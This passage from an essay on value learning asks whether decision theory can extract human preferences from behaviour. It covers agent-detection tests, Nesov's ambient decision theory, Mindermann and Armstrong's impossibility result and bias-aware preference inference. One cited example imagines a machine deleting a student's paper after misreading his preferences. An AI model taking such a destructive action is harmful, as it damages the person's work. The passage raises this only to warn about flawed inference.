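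The commenter answered that approving or disapproving of something can also be a decision, so what people endorse counts as evidence along with what they buy. But much of what people do is not decision-making to any significant extent. An action counts as a decision only if it follows a "consequentialist loop", in which the way utility depends on the action leads to the action itself. The homeowner signs the form because of what signing will do for her after a fire. If she sneezes while signing, the sneeze may smudge her signature, but that is not why she sneezed.

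The commenter then sketched a method:

1. Collect many simple events that involve the person, such as the pressing of a button on a keyboard. Include hypothetical events, such as what she would conclude if she reflected on an abstract problem.
2. Treat the events as consequentialist decisions, and ask which goal each of them would serve.
3. Choose the formally defined goal that has the most power to explain all the events together.

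Of the proposals in these discussions, this comes closest to giving the derivation thesis a procedure. The explanation takes its form from decision theory and its content from facts about the person. Because the data include hypothetical reflection, the person's considered judgments enter at the start, whereas someone who favours two steps would add them later.

The other participant objected that the method cannot give the result that a question is confused. Equally powerful methods could produce a yes or a no about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. That answer would be garbage, and the participant asked why an answer about human preferences should be any better. The commenter replied that the method treats pressing the keys as an action and is used to work out what the action achieves, rather than to collect people's answers to questions. A few key presses are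 too little evidence for fitting a goal, so nobody could apply the method to a single remark about trees. A goal fitted to such remarks also wouldn't help explain what the words mean.

The reply deals with the trees, but it doesn't answer another version of the objection. Some goal will always explain more than the others, even if it explains very little. Suppose the best goal accounts for 90% of a person's actions and the next best for 50%. An adviser could reasonably act on the first. If the figures are 31% and 30%, he has little reason to choose the first over the second. The natural remedy is to report how well the best goal explains the person's actions and to give no answer when it explains them badly, much as Lewis accepted that Karl might have no determinate desires.

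One LessWrong commenter thought that people can be modeled as goal-directed agents with a few biases only at a very coarse level, because goals and decisions are "leaky abstractions" that arise from mechanical processes. Even if that is true, a coarse model would be enough for the homeowner's adviser, who only wants to know whether the homeowner dreads losing her house, but not for someone who planned to search every possible future for the one she would like best.

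### Rocks, thermostats and people

Researchers have since tried to state exactly what separates an agent from other things. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau et al., 2018) compares describing a system as a device, by listing its output for each input, with describing it as an agent, by naming a function it optimises. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behaviour.

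For example, suppose an observer tries a thermostat at ten temperatures and finds that it turns the heating on at the five lowest and off at the five highest. If the thermostat is a device, and every list of ten responses is equally likely, the probability of these responses is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If it is an agent that aims at some target temperature, the target may lie below all ten temperatures, above all ten or in one of the nine gaps between them. If these eleven possibilities are equally likely, the probability of the same responses is 1 in 11. The responses are therefore about 93 times more likely if the thermostat is an agent, and an observer who started with even odds should be about 99% confident that it is one.

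But engineers don't consider every list of responses equally likely, because they know that many devices follow a rule of the form "on below this temperature, off above it". If the observer gives half of the probability for devices to the eleven rules of that kind, the responses have a probability of about 1 in 22 on the device description. The agent description then makes them only about twice as likely, and his confidence drops to about 66%. If he gives all of the probability to those rules, both descriptions make the responses equally likely. The thermostat behaves the same way in each case, so the result depends on which devices the observer thought likely before he looked. More readings of the same kind would not help once he considers the simple rule possible.

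Saying that the rock "wants to stay here" predicts no more than saying that it "never moves", so the goal adds nothing. A list of the homeowner's responses, however, would be too long to write out. She drives to work by another road when the usual one is closed, and takes the train when her car breaks down. The single goal of getting to work predicts these responses and many that nobody has observed.

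*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) instead tests whether the system would act differently if its actions had other effects on the world. This comes close to the commenter's consequentialist loop, because it checks whether an action's effects help explain why the system performs it.

| | Change in the effects | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Lying still now sets off an alarm | It lies still |
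| Thermostat | Its switch now runs a cooler instead of a heater | It still switches on when the room is cold, and makes it colder |
| Homeowner | The policy no longer covers fire, and she knows it | She doesn't buy it |

So the thermostat fails the test, although its behaviour fits a target temperature perfectly. But its designers would have wired it the other way round if they had known about the cooler. The thermostat and the process that produced it, taken together, do adapt, and the goal of that larger system is the designers' goal. The animal that went on pressing the lever for poisoned cheese fails the test on the first morning, but it will probably pass within a few days, as the habit wears off. An observer therefore has to decide how much time to allow and how much of the surroundings to include.

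The test gives sensible answers to some questions about the insurance policy. Suppose the policy lapsed because the reminder went to the homeowner's old address. She would have done nothing even if she had been going to lose everything she owned as a result, so the lapse was not a decision. The test may also exclude her original purchase. If the salesman hurried her so much that she would have signed anything, her signature did not depend on what the policy would do for her. But if she bought the policy because she overestimates the risk of fire, she would not have bought one that excluded fire, so the purchase counts as a decision, though the adviser still has to work out whether it was a good one.

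It also matters what she knows about the changed effects. If the insurer removes fire cover in a clause she never reads, she will buy the policy as before, and her purchase will look no more like a decision than the rock's lying still. The observer therefore has to imagine that she finds out, and to assume how much she could take in and how much it would change her other beliefs. Elliott raised this difficulty about hypothetical choices in general.

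A yes-or-no test also gives no way to compare someone who pursues a goal steadily with someone who does so now and then. One can instead measure how much a goal improves the observer's predictions. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which serves the goal better, and takes the better one with probability *p*. Someone guessing blindly is uncertain by one bit per choice. Knowing the goal and *p* reduces this uncertainty by

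1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. This is 1 if she always takes the better option, about 0.53 if she does so 90% of the time, about 0.03 at 60%, and 0 if she is as likely to take one as the other. A score of this kind would let the commenter's method report that no goal fits. A low score is ambiguous, though. She may hardly care about the goal, or she may care a great deal and often misjudge which option serves it.

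Such tests draw on decision theory for the idea that agents choose actions for the sake of their consequences, which counts in favour of the derivation thesis. But theorists disagree about whether causal or evidential dependence matters. The voter who sees her vote as a sign of what similar people will do would stay at home if she learned that they decide independently of her. She votes because of what her vote indicates, while the test in *Discovering Agents* varies what an action causes. If she hardly cares about the effects of her single vote, a causal version of the test may miss a decision that an evidential version would find.

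### Describing what she chose between

Once the observer has found a decision, he must say what its possible outcomes were. The philosopher John Broome gives the example of a traveller who is offered three holidays, two at a time. He chooses Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him, staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and mountaineering over staying at home because he would feel like a coward if he stayed.

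Described this way, his preferences form a cycle and violate transitivity. But the traveller can reply that there are two ways of staying at home. Staying there when the alternative was Rome is pleasant, and staying there when the alternative was a mountain is cowardly. If these are different outcomes, his choices reveal this ranking:

home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering

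The utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 fit it, and the cycle has gone.

The traveller's reply seems reasonable, since people do care about cowardice. But someone who takes tea over coffee, coffee over milk and milk over tea can give the same reply, which is also what let us assign utilities to the mind with the cycle among A, B and C. The rule against cycles then forbids nothing, since no outcome appears in two different choices. The axioms can exclude something only if somebody says which differences between outcomes may matter to a person.

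Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice would count as such a difference, but merely having had tea on offer would not. Under this rule, some preferences can violate the axioms, but applying it requires a view about which preferences are rational that goes beyond consistency. On the strict reading of the derivation thesis, such a view is a normative assumption, unless it can be derived from decision theory alone that cowardice matters and the presence of tea does not.

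An extraction can't avoid the assumption by separating outcomes whenever the person cares about the difference, because what she cares about is what it is supposed to find out. The observer could ask her, or look for signs in her brain that the two cases feel different to her. But people may feel some differences that they would rather ignore. A shopper may feel differently about a jacket at $80 and the same jacket reduced from $120 to $80, and still regard her excitement about the discount as a weakness. Whether the discount counts as part of the outcome determines whether she got something she wanted or the shop tricked her.

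The homeowner's purchase can also be explained this way. Suppose that she knows the true risk of fire, 1 in 2,000, and has the utilities in the original table, but would worry all year without insurance. If the worry lowers her utility by *w* whether or not there is a fire, not buying is worth 999.5 − *w* and buying is worth about 998.95. She should therefore buy the policy if *w* is more than about 0.55, on a scale where losing everything lowers her utility by 1,000. A very small amount of worry is enough to explain the purchase, without any unusual dread of fire or mistake about the risk.

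The adviser has to know whether to include her worry in the outcomes, because that affects both whether he should renew the policy and what else he should do. If the policy is worth buying only for peace of mind, renewing it without telling her achieves nothing. He might do better to talk her through the fire statistics and save her the $100. He might also think the worry is another symptom of overestimating the risk, in which case including it in the outcomes would treat a mistake as a preference.

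### Controlling a definition

Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, developed an approach to decision theory that doesn't require listing the outcomes in advance. LessWrong Wiki's *Ambient decision theory* classes it as a variant of updateless decision theory, an earlier theory by Wei Dai. In Dai's theory, an agent uses an unspecified "mathematical intuition module" to infer what depends on its decision. Nesov's version replaces the module with formal logic.

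His post *Controlling Constant Programs* describes a decision problem as two computer programs that take no input. The program agent() outputs 1 or 2, and the program world() outputs a payoff. In a version of Newcomb's problem, 1 means taking one box and 2 means taking both. Here world() contains the predictor, a third program that looks nothing like agent() but always gives the same output.

Since the world program has no input, its output is as fixed as the hundredth digit of pi, and it may seem that there is nothing left to control. But the agent doesn't know the output. It searches for proofs of statements that connect its action to the payoff, and finds these:

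agent() = 1 ⇒ world() = 1,000,000

agent() = 2 ⇒ world() = 1,000

It then takes one box, because that action has the higher payoff. It worked out from the definitions of the programs, without being told, that the payoff depends on the predictor's output as well as its own. Nesov argues that an agent does worse if the problem comes with a ready-made account of how the payoff depends on its action. The agent may then consider only the place where its own choice enters, and overlook that the prediction also varies with its choice. He calls this form of control "ambient" because the agent may exert it from anywhere its decision has logical consequences, not just from where its body is.

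The method works only as long as the agent can't predict its own action. In logic, any statement of the form "if P, then Q" is true when P is false, so if the agent takes one box, "agent() = 2 ⇒ world() = 10,000,000,000" is true. An agent that could prove in advance that it would take one box could then prove this statement, and would take both boxes to get the ten billion, contradicting its first proof. One reader suggested having the agent immediately perform any action that it proves it will not perform. If its reasoning is consistent, it can then never find such a proof. The LessWrong Wiki lists several later posts on these difficulties, including one about spurious proofs that make themselves true.

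In a sequel, Nesov used the same idea to describe a preference as a fixed definition of a single number, the actual utility U. The definition can be a program or any other set of axioms that picks out a value. The agent's action A is defined separately by the agent's program, and neither definition has to mention the other. The agent tries to derive from the two definitions a function F such that F(A) = U and the agent can prove what F(X) is for every possible action X. F gives the utility of each action, which other decision theories calculate from a table of outcomes, and finding F is most of what the agent has to do in Nesov's theory.

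For example, the homeowner's preference might be a definition of U in terms of her house, her savings and the coming year, with no mention of insurance. Choosing well would mean discovering how U depends on whether she signs. Whether she can do this depends on how U is defined, not on its value. If U is in fact 998, then "998" is also a correct definition, but nobody could use it to decide anything.

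One reader thought that a preference should be a function rather than a program, since many programs can compute the same function and an agent with limited time may be able to prove different things about each program. The reply was that a program without inputs computes only a constant, so all the information has to be in the definition. That may be right for a theory of how agents decide, but it makes preferences harder to extract. Von Neumann's observer needed a set of numbers, up to a change of scale, while an observer who wants a preference in Nesov's sense needs the wording of a definition, because two logically equivalent definitions could lead someone with an hour to think to different actions.

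The commenter who proposed looking for goals in decisions made a related point about outcomes, doubting that one can even fix the notion of a "state of the world" in advance. A program's output is an abstract property of its source code, and an agent can sometimes control the output without controlling the code. If a printout of the predictor's program lies in a sealed envelope, nothing the agent does now will change the printout. But the program's output depends on what the agent decides, because the two always agree. If the world as a whole has important properties of this kind, a utility function over its states would miss them, because it would have to give the same number to "this printout, and the program outputs 1" and "this printout, and the program outputs 2".

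A critic could answer that only one of these is possible. Given the ink, logic determines the output, so a function over states leaves out nothing that could really have been different. But the agent does not yet know which one is impossible, and that is what it is deliberating about. To choose, it has to compare the two, and it can't if they have the same utility by definition. So the argument is fairly strong against using states of the world as the agent's options in deliberation. It is weaker about what people value, since a person who cares only about how things physically turn out would lose nothing by ranking complete physical histories.

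Someone else in these discussions objected to the word "control". He said that whether the number of his open eyes is odd or even depends on him, but that he would not call this controlling a mathematical function. If a light came on whenever the number was odd, he would say he controlled the light. A supporter of the ambient view replied that the notion of control serves to present a decision's consequences so that the agent's preference can rank them, and so it has to cover abstract things if people can value them. The sceptic thought this would bring every problem in the philosophy of mathematics into ethics, and predicted a great many decision theories whose recommendations differed with the smallest details of framing. The supporter called that prospect scary and hoped for a simpler understanding.

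A utility function that ranks possible universes as our best physics describes them needs new inputs whenever physics changes. Leaving physical states out of the definition would at least avoid this problem. The homeowner's fear of losing her home did not change when physicists stopped believing in indivisible atoms, so it was presumably never a ranking of arrangements of atoms. But a definition that mentions "her home" has to specify what counts as her home, and an observer will not find that written down in her brain.

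Nesov's posts explain how an agent can act on a preference it already has, but leave open how to obtain a preference from a person. A participant in the related discussions hoped to find a relatively "canonical" procedure for extracting a preference from an agent's program, while calling preferences themselves "inherently non-canonical". According to another comment, asking people would not be enough, because a full preference has to compare strategies that are too big for a person to comprehend. An observer would have to piece together the definition of the preference from the small choices people can understand, and people sometimes contradict themselves in those choices.

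## Separating what people want from their mistakes

An observer who knows which of a person's movements are decisions, and what the options were each time, still doesn't know when the person chose badly. A smoker may buy cigarettes every day and wish every day that he had quit. If the observer takes the purchases at face value, he will conclude that the smoker wants to go on smoking. He needs a reason to call them mistakes instead, and in 2018 Mindermann and Armstrong proved that he cannot get that reason from behaviour alone. This is the main argument against the derivation thesis, and it holds even if the observer has far more data than anyone will ever have.

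### Planners and rewards

The argument comes from inverse reinforcement learning, a field of computer science that tries to infer what an agent wants from how it behaves. Researchers there represent wants by a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation and does the job of a utility function. A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation, including situations that never arise. Mindermann and Armstrong add a planner, which takes a reward function as its input and produces a policy. The planner contains all of a person's intelligence and all of the person's biases. If *p* is the planner, *R* the reward function and *π* the policy, then

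p(R) = π

A planner and a reward function are compatible with a person's behaviour if they satisfy this equation. The observer wants to know *R*, but even with unlimited data he learns only *π*. He is like someone who knows that two numbers add up to 10 and has to say what one of them is.

Take a man who tells his friends that he wants to diet, buys fruit at the supermarket, and eats cake whenever somebody puts it in front of him. At least six pairs are compatible with what he does:

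| Account | Planner | Reward function | His mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak will | Chooses well, except that it takes any cake within reach | Being slim is good | Eating the cake |
| Appearances | Always chooses the best action | Cake is good, and so is a reputation for dieting | None |
| Indifferent | Produces this policy whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | None |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he in fact does, 0 for anything else | None |
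| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he in fact does, 0 for anything else | Everything he does |
| Reversed | Does what the weak-willed planner would do with the opposite reward function | Being slim is bad | Buying fruit and talking about his diet |

Most people would choose the first account or perhaps the second. But all six predict the same actions in every situation, so neither watching him for longer nor asking him would help. His answer is another action that all six predict. On the appearances account, for example, he talks about his diet because he likes people to think he is on one.

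The general proof takes one line. For any reward function at all, there is a planner that produces the man's policy whatever reward function it receives, so every reward function is compatible with his behaviour. The same point holds for an observer who works with probabilities. To calculate how likely the behaviour is if the man has a certain reward function, he has to add up the possibilities for the planner:

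P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The man's behaviour does not tell the observer what to use for P(p), the probability of each planner before he has seen anything.

Rescaling someone's utilities is harmless, but this kind of ambiguity can do a great deal of harm. Suppose an adviser fills the man's fridge with either fruit or cake. Whichever he chooses, some compatible reward function makes it the worst thing he could have done. If he tosses a coin, he loses on average half of what is at stake. Mindermann and Armstrong adapt an earlier theorem to show that, in general, whatever the adviser does, under some compatible reward function he loses at least half as much as he could possibly lose.

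In an informal version of the argument, Armstrong gives an example in which the observer knows an agent's complete program and behaviour. The agent keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a button marked X, then switches to a second button. If the outsider presses X again, the agent switches back. Perhaps the agent likes the first button, and pressing X is like forcing brain surgery on it. Perhaps it likes the second, and X frees it from an annoying social obligation. Or perhaps X changes which button gives it pleasure. All three explanations fit the program, which is so short that there is nothing more to learn about the agent.

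One reader replied that the example leaves out biology. If pressing X made the agent less likely to survive and reproduce, we could say that X had damaged it. But this assumes that an agent's goals match evolution's, which Mindermann and Armstrong deny for humans. Couples who use contraception aren't making a mistake just because they will have fewer descendants.

### Choosing the simplest explanation

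Scientists also face data that fit countless theories, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. An observer could apply it to planners and reward functions. One might expect it to eliminate the greedy account of the dieter, because that account looks contrived.

Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Suppose the shortest program for the dieter's policy is 1,000,000 bits long. The argument then has four steps:

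1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can obtain the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. If the instruction to do so takes 100 bits, no compatible pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits, because adding the instruction would give a program for the policy of under 1,000,000 bits.
2. Anyone who has the policy can easily build the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs. For the greedy pair, for example, the program checks whether an action is the one in the policy and assigns it 1 or 0. If this also takes about 100 bits, each of the three pairs needs at most about 1,000,100 bits.
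3. So these three pairs are within about 200 bits of the shortest possible pair, which is a tiny difference on this scale.
4. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function leaves the policy unchanged and takes only a few more bits. So whatever the reasonable pair is, a pair with exactly the opposite reward function is about as simple.

These steps amount to a proof if the programming language is "reasonable", meaning that operations like reversing a sign are short in it. This condition is needed because a program's length depends on the language, and someone could invent a language in which the reasonable pair is a single character and all the others are enormously long. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language, but this condition is easy to meet.

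Mindermann and Armstrong also claim that the reasonable pair is much more complex than the shortest ones. If so, Occam's razor would favour the wrong accounts. They label their claim a conjecture, and they cannot prove it because nobody has precisely defined "reasonable".

They offer three reasons for it. First, a reasonable pair has to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to get such differences right for each person. Second, people disagree about what is rational. When psychologists asked about the Allais choices, different people gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So what counts as a mistake seems to depend partly on who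 is judging. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer what people want from their behaviour, without finding one.

Other definitions of simplicity do not obviously help. One can count a program's running time as well as its length, but the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three contrived pairs, but an observer could then describe the dieter as indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends, and divide the complexity between planner and reward function however he liked.

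### The comparison with physics

In 2019, a critic on LessWrong argued that none of the three reasons supports the conjecture. The conjecture depends on whether the reasonable pair is more complex than the shortest program for the policy, not on how complex the pair is on its own. That program may contain the reasonable pair. Perhaps the shortest way to describe what the dieter does is to describe a wish to be slim and a weakness for cake, and then work out how he will act. In that case, the indifferent and greedy pairs would have to contain the reasonable pair to produce the policy, and would be slightly longer than it.

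The critic also argued that a pair can contain more information than a policy without being more complex. Suppose a page consists of "ab" written a thousand times. Its shortest description is the instruction "write 'ab' a thousand times", which also includes how the author produced the page, something we can't learn from the page alone.

The critic also objected that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and some of the possible combinations are contrived too. For example, the universe could have started out empty, with a law specifying everything that has happened since. Or the initial conditions could include the whole of history, with laws that do nothing. Each of these takes only slightly longer to describe than the simplest combination. If that is a reason to distrust Occam's razor in psychology, it seems to be a reason to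 distrust it in physics, where most people think it works.

Armstrong replied that physicists mainly want to predict events, and any pair that predicts them correctly will do. An observer who knows the dieter's whole policy can already predict everything he will do, so dividing the policy into wants and biases is a separate task. The critic answered that physicists need the right division too, because they want to know what would have happened if things had been different. For example, if the law were that everything that has happened would happen, then publishing nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing.

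I think another participant gave the better reason for treating the two cases differently. The laws of nature apply again at every moment, so history contains a vast number of examples of the same laws acting on different conditions. But we only see the dieter's planner acting on the dieter's reward function. To study his planner separately, we would need to see what he would do if he wanted other things.

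Armstrong also defended the conjecture directly. A pair lets us calculate how large a mistake each action is, by comparing its reward with the best reward available. The contrived pairs give the same answer in every situation, while the reasonable pair gives a long and complicated list. Armstrong argued that because the reasonable pair contains information about both behaviour and mistakes, it has to be more complex than a description of the behaviour alone, unless there is a simple way of getting the mistakes from the behaviour. The critic thought that this begged the question, because if behaviour results from wants and biases, the information about mistakes was already used to produce the behaviour. Armstrong granted that this was possible, but took people's failure to find a simple way of calculating biases from behaviour as evidence against it.

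Even if the critic is right, the reversed pair remains, and the dispute over it depends on how much a few bits matter. In the standard formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves the probability of a hypothesis, so a pair that is 10 bits longer is 1,024 times less likely. Reversing the signs twice restores the original pair, so reversal can't always make a pair longer. If it did, the razor would reject the account on which the dieter wants to be heavy. Which version is shorter may depend on a programmer's conventions. For example, a program that looks for the lowest body weight is about as short as one that looks for the greatest slimness. If we read the first program as a planner that always seeks the least of what the dieter wants, then he wants to be heavy.

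We could add the assumption that people don't systematically pursue the opposite of what they want. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested testing accounts of what people want on an obvious case. That morning he had used a knife to make a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, so any account on which he really wanted to stab himself must be wrong. Armstrong agreed that particular reward functions are easy to exclude this way, but said that so many unreasonable ones would be left that excluding them all would amount to writing out the right one by hand. The reader expected a few general constraints and a large set of data to be enough. Neither had a worked-out set of constraints to test.

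The critic did not think Occam's razor was sufficient either. Better theories of the brain would probably describe many components, without a clean division into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to debate which components an adviser should be faithful to and which to try to improve on. Another participant said it would be astonishing if human behaviour really came from a reward function in the head.

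So the derivation thesis could still hold, despite the argument from simplicity, if the shortest account of a person's behaviour contained one part that worked like a set of wants and another that worked like a process for satisfying them. An observer could then find both parts by ordinary scientific reasoning and use decision theory to tell which was which. Nobody has shown that people are like this, and the three valuation systems that interested Muehlhauser suggest that people divide less neatly.

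### The earlier argument in economics

Economists had already faced a similar problem. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin argued that choices cannot show what is good for a person, even if she is perfectly rational, because her well-being may depend on which options she had as well as the one she took.

For example, a woman may be happiest when there are only apples in the house. If there is also candy, she eats it, because resisting it would be even more unpleasant. Offering to take the candy away won't reveal what makes her happiest if accepting would make her feel like a weakling. She will always refuse, although she would be happier if someone removed the candy without asking her. Her choices are then exactly the same as those of a woman who prefers candy to apples and never feels tempted.

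*Choices, situations, and happiness* (2008), by the same economists, separates two assumptions that economists normally make together. The first is that a person always chooses the option that makes her happiest, given the options she has. The second is that how happy an option makes her does not depend on what else was available. The usual inference from choices to well-being needs both assumptions, but choices can't establish either, and decision theory could provide at most the first.

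Conversely, Kőszegi and Rabin argue that a model of a fully rational person can reproduce the predictions of any theory about mistakes. For example, some people bet on tails after a run of heads because they think tails is due (the gambler's fallacy). An economist who denies that people make mistakes can say that these people enjoy betting on tails after a run of heads.

Kőszegi and Rabin think this explanation is silly, and are more optimistic than Mindermann and Armstrong about what behaviour can reveal. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), they propose a method with three steps:

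1. Make a very weak assumption about what a person wants, so that her bets reveal her beliefs. For example, assume that a dollar is worth as much to her if a coin lands heads as if it lands tails.
2. Compare her beliefs with the true probabilities. Suppose her bets imply that tails has a 50% chance when she has seen no tosses, 55% after six heads and 45% after six tails. Then either the weak assumption is false or she is mistaken about coins.
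3. Look for a general theory of her wants and mistakes that explains these bets and as much of her other behaviour as possible.

We can then use the theory to infer wants that her behaviour does not satisfy. Suppose that after six heads, she asks for blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, she asks for the opposite, and before seeing any tosses, she has no preference between the two arrangements. Since she thinks the other side is due after each run, she must like blueberries better. If we insisted that she was rational and just enjoyed certain bets, we could not learn from her choices which berries she prefers.

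This method could help the homeowner's adviser find out whether she overestimates the risk of fire. He could offer her small bets on fires in a distant town. If she accepts odds that make sense only when 1 in 500 houses burns down each year, but the true figure there is 1 in 2,000, she probably overestimates the risk to her own house too. The adviser has to assume that money is worth the same to her whether or not a stranger's house burns down, and that she judges both risks in the same way.

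Hardly anyone would object to those assumptions, but the first is normative, since none of her choices could establish it. So the method supports the looser version of the derivation thesis and counts against the strict one.

The method also works better for mistakes in prediction than for mistakes about what things are worth. After a large lunch, the dieter may bet that he will refuse cake in the evening, and lose. That shows that he mispredicted his own behaviour, since he presumably wanted to win. It doesn't show whether the mistake was eating the cake or thinking after lunch that he wouldn't want it. We can compare his prediction with a true probability, but there is no similar fact, outside his own attitudes, about how much a slice of cake is worth.

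### Does decision theory include a theory of error?

These results create a dilemma for the derivation thesis. If an interpreter who uses decision theory to infer preferences from choices assumes that people always choose as they should, he can never count a choice as a mistake. He has to conclude that a dieter who eats cake wants both the cake and a reputation for dieting. If he allows for mistakes, he needs to know when people make them and in which direction, and he cannot learn that from a theory of what people should choose. He can use the theory to classify eating the cake as a mistake only if he already assumes that the dieter would rather be slim.

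A supporter of the thesis can reply that decision theory does rule out some of the six accounts. On Lewis's view, a state counts as a desire partly because it leads people to act in ways that satisfy it. An indifferent planner makes no use of the reward function, so it is hard to see how that function represents anything the man wants. The anti-greedy account fares even worse, and on the account that he wants to be heavy, he acts against his wishes whenever there is no cake in front of him. I think this reply is good, and it removes the most alarming possibilities. But by the same standard, the appearances account, on which he does nothing irrational, is better than the weak-will account. The greedy account, which is the Texas Sharpshooter function again, also meets the standard. To prefer the weak-will account, the interpreter has to accept some irrationality in exchange for more believable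 wants. Lewis could do this because he had a principle of charity about desires as well as a principle of rationality.

The supporter could also say that mistakes are violations of the axioms. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, give this some support. They gave people incentives to report which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries. People whose choices conflicted with an axiom they wanted to follow were given a chance to reconsider. Many wanted to follow the standard axioms and changed their choices to fit, so these people, at least, accept the axioms themselves rather than having an economist impose them.

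But Savage could repair his Allais choices in two ways, so an outsider can't tell from a violation alone which choice was wrong. The experiment avoids this problem by letting people make their own corrections, and an adviser who relies on those corrections is learning from the people as well as from the axioms. Many mistakes also don't violate any axiom. For example, the homeowner could overestimate the risk of fire and still make consistent choices.

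Another option is to treat mistakes as random slips. Dembo, an economist, describes a procedure for measuring the error in one person's choices, assuming that a rational process produces them and random errors in carrying it out distort them. But choices may also vary because what the person wants varies. If the dieter takes cake on three evenings out of ten, he may have a fixed dislike of eating cake and slip on those three evenings, or he may really want it on those evenings and not on the others. Both explanations fit the same frequencies, but an adviser should keep cake out of the house in the first case and have some available in the second.

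The most natural way for decision theory to explain mistakes on its own is to take into account the time and effort that thinking requires. A person who has thousands of decisions to make should settle most of them by quick rules, and those rules will sometimes fail. In principle, we could work out which rules a sensible person with limited time would use, and therefore which mistakes to expect. Mindermann and Armstrong accept that an observer could learn something this way about which planners are likely, but they think the method would be extremely difficult in practice and assumes that our goals are roughly those of evolution. The observer would at least have to know which circumstances the rules were suited to and what they were supposed to achieve there, but he is still trying to discover what people want to achieve.

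In everyday cases the difficulty may be small. Bouacida and Martin (2019) applied two cautious methods that don't model how people make mistakes to standard laboratory and real-world data. For most individuals, the methods left little doubt about which of the available options should be selected. But these methods infer what is good for people from their choices, and detect problems mainly where those choices conflict. If the dieter eats cake every time, his choices don't conflict, and the methods will recommend cake.

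### Inferring wants from biased behaviour

Computer scientists have added assumptions about bias and tested how well the inference then works. In an early example close to the dieter's case, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) modelled agents who walk around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. The agents may have false beliefs about which places are open, and may also discount the future hyperbolically, which means that an outcome *d* steps away counts for only 1/(1 + *kd*) of its value, where *k* measures how impatient the agent is.

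Like the investor who backed out of her plan, such an agent can give in to temptation. For example, let *k* be 1. Suppose a donut is worth 10 when the agent eats it and −4 one step later, while a meal at a vegetarian cafe is worth 2 at first and 10 one step later. The meal is better overall, by 12 to 6. If the donut shop is five steps away and the cafe seven, the agent prefers the cafe:

donut: 10/6 − 4/7 ≈ 1.10

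cafe: 2/8 + 10/9 ≈ 1.36

But the route passes the donut shop. At its door, the cafe is still two steps away, and the agent changes its mind:

donut: 10/1 − 4/2 = 8

cafe: 2/3 + 10/4 ≈ 3.17

An agent that does not foresee this sets off for the cafe and ends up eating a donut, while one that does may take a longer route to avoid the shop.

Evans and colleagues used this model to infer preferences from behaviour. In one test, an agent went to a donut shop two times out of three and to a cafe once. Using a model without temptation, they inferred that the agent preferred donuts. When the model included temptation, the probability that the agent preferred the cafe was 0.59. That is not much better than even, but it shows that an observer can reasonably conclude that someone prefers what he chooses less often.

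They also asked 120 people to explain such behaviour. Participants, who had already seen signs that the agent preferred the cafe, gave the highest ratings to explanations that mentioned giving in to temptation or avoiding it. So the model's assumptions resemble the ones people make about each other. Mindermann and Armstrong expected this. Their theorem applies to human observers too, so since we often agree about each other's mistakes, they infer that we share normative assumptions we did not learn from observation. But this agreement does not show that people are right. The model also included only a few kinds of planner, none of them indifferent or anti-greedy, so it was not tested on distinguishing those from the reasonable ones.

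A model that assumes the wrong bias can do worse than one that assumes none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. He underestimated how long the work would take. An observer who attributes the missed deadline to impatience may infer that he enjoys writing late at night, and a machine that acted on this inference might delete the paper so that he could enjoy writing it again.

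Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data, using a neural network. Because of the impossibility result, they still had to assume something about the person, and in both versions of their method they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. In one version, they also assumed that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. The observer can then learn the planner from those tasks and use it to infer what the person wants in the others. In the other version, they assumed instead that the person is close to optimal.

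They tested the idea on simulated agents with known biases, such as overconfidence and short-sightedness. Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network was an imprecise planner, and this worsened the results more than learning improved them. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, such methods would need some built-in knowledge of human biases. A better network could reduce the imprecision, but the method would still need assumptions about those biases.

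Irrational behaviour can also reveal more than rational behaviour, if the observer knows what kind of irrationality to expect. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), someone near a hole can try to reach either of two rewards. A rational person would move away from the hole whichever reward was more valuable, so an observer couldn't infer from the move which one they prefer. An optimist would take the risk and go for the more valuable reward, which would show their preference.

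*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reaches a similarly surprising conclusion about people who have to choose between two actions without knowing all the facts. Take a doctor who thinks that failing to treat a sick patient is four times as bad as treating a healthy one. If the chance that a patient is sick is *q*, she should treat the patient when

4 × q > 1 × (1 − q)

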